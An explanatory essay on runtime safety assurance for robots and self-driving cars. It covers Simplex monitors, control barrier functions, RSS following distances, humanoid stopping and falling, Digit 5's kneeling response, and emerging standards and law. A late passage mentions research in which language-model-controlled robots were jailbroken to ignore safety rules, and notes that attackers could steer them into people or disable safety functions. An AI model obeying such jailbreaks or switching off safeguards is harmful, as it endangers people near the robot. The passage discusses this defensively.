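Mobile robots and cars can't do their work if they are always limited to 0.4 metres per second, so their developers often add software that checks what the policy is about to do and intervenes if necessary. This is called runtime assurance. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the robot until a monitor detects that the robot is about to enter a situation from which a simple backup controller couldn't recover. The backup then takes over.

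The hospital robot needs 75 centimetres to brake from full speed. If its monitor checks the distance ahead 20 times a second, the robot can roll another 7.5 centimetres between checks. The backup must therefore take over while at least 83 centimetres remain, plus a margin for other delays. Developers have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the backup works, but they don't have to prove anything about the policy, however opaque it is.

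A control barrier function corrects the policy more gradually. Engineers define a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. At every step, the software picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

so h may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling before it reaches zero. The constant α sets how quickly.

Suppose h is the distance to the child minus half a metre, and α is 1 per second. The child is 2 metres ahead, so h is 1.5, and the gap may shrink by at most 1.5 metres per second. If she is standing still, the robot can carry on at full speed. If she is walking towards it at 1 metre per second, it has to slow to 0.5. A perception system that detects her but ignores her motion, as π0.5 ignored the speed of the conveyor belt, would let the robot drive three times too fast without violating the rule. (This simple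 version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Practical ones include its braking limits.)

For cars, the best-known scheme is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time, during which the car behind may still be accelerating at a. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the distance is 23 metres for a response time of half a second and 34 metres for one second.

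RSS also covers people the car can't see yet. Where a parked van blocks the view, the car must assume that someone may come out from behind it at a reasonable speed. The maximum speed that counts as reasonable is a choice, and if it is set at walking pace, the guarantee doesn't cover a running child.

All these safeguards depend on assumptions:

| Safeguard | What it must perceive | What it assumes about motion | If it doesn't detect the person |
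|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Whether the gate is open | People don't climb over | It still protects anyone outside |
| Separation monitoring | Distance to the nearest object | A top speed for people, a known braking time for the robot | The robot keeps moving at full speed |
| Force limiting | Nothing beforehand | The robot stays within its speed and force limits | It hits the person, but gently |
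| Simplex | When recovery is about to become impossible | The backup can still stop the robot | The backup never takes over |
| Control barrier function | Positions and speeds | A correct model of how both move | The policy's action goes through unchanged |
| RSS | Other road users, blocked views | Others accelerate and brake within limits | The car keeps no distance from the person |

Most of these monitors can correct a bad decision but not a missed detection. Using two different sensors helps if they don't fail together. If a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of images and the misses are independent, it will miss them in three images in a row only one time in a million. But if it misses them because they are crouching behind a trolley, it will probably miss them in all three.

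Safety ratings don't guarantee protection from a robot's misjudgments. Engineers rate safety functions by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which mostly reflects broken components. A neural network can fail to detect a crouching child even when its hardware is working properly.

### When stopping is dangerous

The monitors also need a safe action to fall back on, and for most of them that action is stopping the robot. An ordinary robot arm can cut the power to its motors, and its brakes then hold it in place. Stopping is not always safe, however, because an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped until somebody moves the arm.

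A walking robot falls over if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fail-passive gap" between safety rules, which assume that a machine is harmless once it is off, and humanoids, which are harmless only while their balance software keeps working. A humanoid may also fall if it stops too abruptly, and if a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first.

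Ding and colleagues work for Siemens, which makes industrial safety controllers. They built a small work cell for a Unitree G1, the model that kicked the boy in Xinjiang, and put a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beams, the stop command travels through a chain of devices to the robot:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads and processes the signal | 19–50 ms |
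| Command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms normally, up to 192 ms before a timeout |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The estimated worst case is about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres. That total seems to assume the normal wireless delay. With the longest delay before the timeout, it rises to nearly 1.3 seconds, and the person gets about 30 centimetres further. Either way, the robot's mechanical response takes up most of the time, so faster electronics would barely shrink the safety zone.

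The testers also cut the robot's connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22 per cent. The testers have not yet reported how reliably the robot stops when someone enters the cell.

Siemens calculates about one dangerous failure per 136 million hours for a conventional emergency stop that cuts the power. Nobody can give such a figure for the humanoid, because its stop depends on a balance policy whose failure rate is unknown. Ding and colleagues mention a network that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely and triggers the stop before it is too late. This may well prevent falls, but the network only estimates the probability of a safe stop and cannot guarantee one.

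A car, by contrast, is stable when it stops, but it may then be in the way of an ambulance or the lorry behind it. This is why the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. Always stopping is too simple a rule for traffic, but a car that sometimes drives on has to understand its surroundings well enough to decide when, and the safeguard was meant to work without that understanding.

### Remote help

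A common solution is for the robot to stop and ask a person, but a hospital's remote operators, like Waymo's remote workers, could rarely help in an emergency. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, as a surprised driver does, and sending the video and the command adds 0.2 seconds, the hospital robot travels over 2.5 metres before it brakes.

The robot therefore needs something safe to do while it waits or if the connection drops. In an early version of the humanoid robot Digit, the safeguard itself created a hazard. *Built for the Real World*, an account by Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, says that the company connected the robot to an external safety controller, and that the robot fell over whenever communication failed.

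Agility then put the safety controller inside the robot, where it can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also gave Digit a category 1 stop. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, the motors keep power until the robot has come to rest without falling. Agility still didn't consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it had put to work for a customer stayed behind barriers.

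### The humanoid that kneels

In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, which it designed to work without those barriers. When the robot detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

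Kneeling is a sensible answer to the fail-passive gap. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall. If it topples while standing, it can hit someone almost two metres away. If it topples while kneeling, it falls a shorter distance and reaches less far. And if the robot is stable in that position without power, it can stay there as long as necessary, even if its software fails or its battery runs out.

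The robot still has to detect the person early enough to sit down before they reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that sitting down takes 1.5 seconds. Someone walking towards the robot covers 2.4 metres in that time. At a blind corner there may be less room than that, so the robot would have to slow down before it gets there. If someone bumps into the robot while it is partway down, it may also be less stable than if it had stood still.

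There is little evidence yet on how well Digit 5 detects people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours hardly show that Digit can detect people. Customers are due to get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and general sales should follow by the end of the year.

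### Humanoid standards and European law

No safety standard covers self-balancing robots at work. ISO explains in its proposal for a new standard that the existing one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots excludes industrial sites. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association that writes standards, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing.

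The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for robots that could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, which experts comment on before member countries vote. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028. Agility, which is helping to write it, plans to sell Digit 5 widely some months before then.

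According to ISO, the draft is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will deal with installing the robots. It doesn't cover a humanoid at a public show or in somebody's kitchen. For homes, ISO is revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update sets no limits or test methods.

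ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This would clearly cover a person detector that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers the more common kind, whose training ends before sale.

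The EU's AI Act also applies to some of these machines. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) review the risks and regulation of robots that use AI. They found that the overlap between the two laws creates confusing requirements, and they warn that rules for industrial robots fit poorly with highly autonomous systems that keep learning.

### Would better awareness make people safer?

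A robot that tracks people well seems clearly safer than one that doesn't. The best evidence is that Waymo's taxis crash far less often than human drivers, by both the company's count and the independent one. The Tempe crash also supports this, since a better forecast might have saved the woman, and no fence or force limit could have protected her on a public road.

The opposing argument is that people will use better robots in more dangerous ways. For example, a technician might spend 20 hours a year inside the fence around a robot arm. If the factory removes the fence and someone works beside the arm for 2,000 hours a year, the arm has to be 100 times safer per hour just to keep the number of injuries the same.

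Robots near people may also become faster. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that it had certification for an arm that works without a fence and can reach 10 metres per second. The arm slows down when its sensors detect someone. If they miss a person and the arm hits her at full speed, it carries about 250 times as much energy as it would at 0.63 metres per second, the chest limit calculated earlier. The certificate covers only the arm, so the company that installs it still has to make the workplace safe. Mantis advertises the arm as ending the trade-off between safety and speed, which suggests that customers will use at least some of the added safety to run their robots faster.

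Both arguments can be right because they concern robots that replace different things. A driverless taxi replaces a human driver on a road where pedestrians were already at risk, so a lower crash rate per mile means fewer injuries unless people travel much more. A humanoid in a warehouse may replace a fenced robot, or a worker carrying boxes who was unlikely to crush anyone. The humanoid then adds a new danger that its better awareness has to offset, though it may also spare the worker back injuries.

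For warehouses and homes, nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Measured crash rates support the case for better awareness, but only for cars, while the case against it relies mainly on arithmetic and companies' stated intentions. This uncertainty is a reason to keep independent speed and force limits as robots improve, and to relax them only after records of injuries per hour near people show that doing so is safe.

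Misuse is harder to weigh, because better tracking can also help an attacker. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people got robots controlled by language models to ignore their safety rules, which is known as jailbreaking, and they warn that attackers could make a robot deliberately run into people. A robot that tracks people badly is a poor weapon, but the same forecast that lets the hospital robot pass behind a running child would let a hijacked one cut her off. Researchers have already built planners that intercept a moving target in a crowd.

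Governments have begun to treat some of these machines as potentially military. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that from 29 December 2026 exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots out of China. China named reconnaissance and bomb disposal among the robots' uses. It made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so attackers will have many robots they could try to hijack.

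A separate safety controller also offers some protection against jailbreaks. If it caps the robot's speed and the policy can't change the cap, the robot stays slow even when jailbroken. Hartmann and colleagues point out that attackers could also switch off the safety functions, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires protection against unauthorised access. That helps against a stranger on the network, but much less against an owner who can open up the robot.
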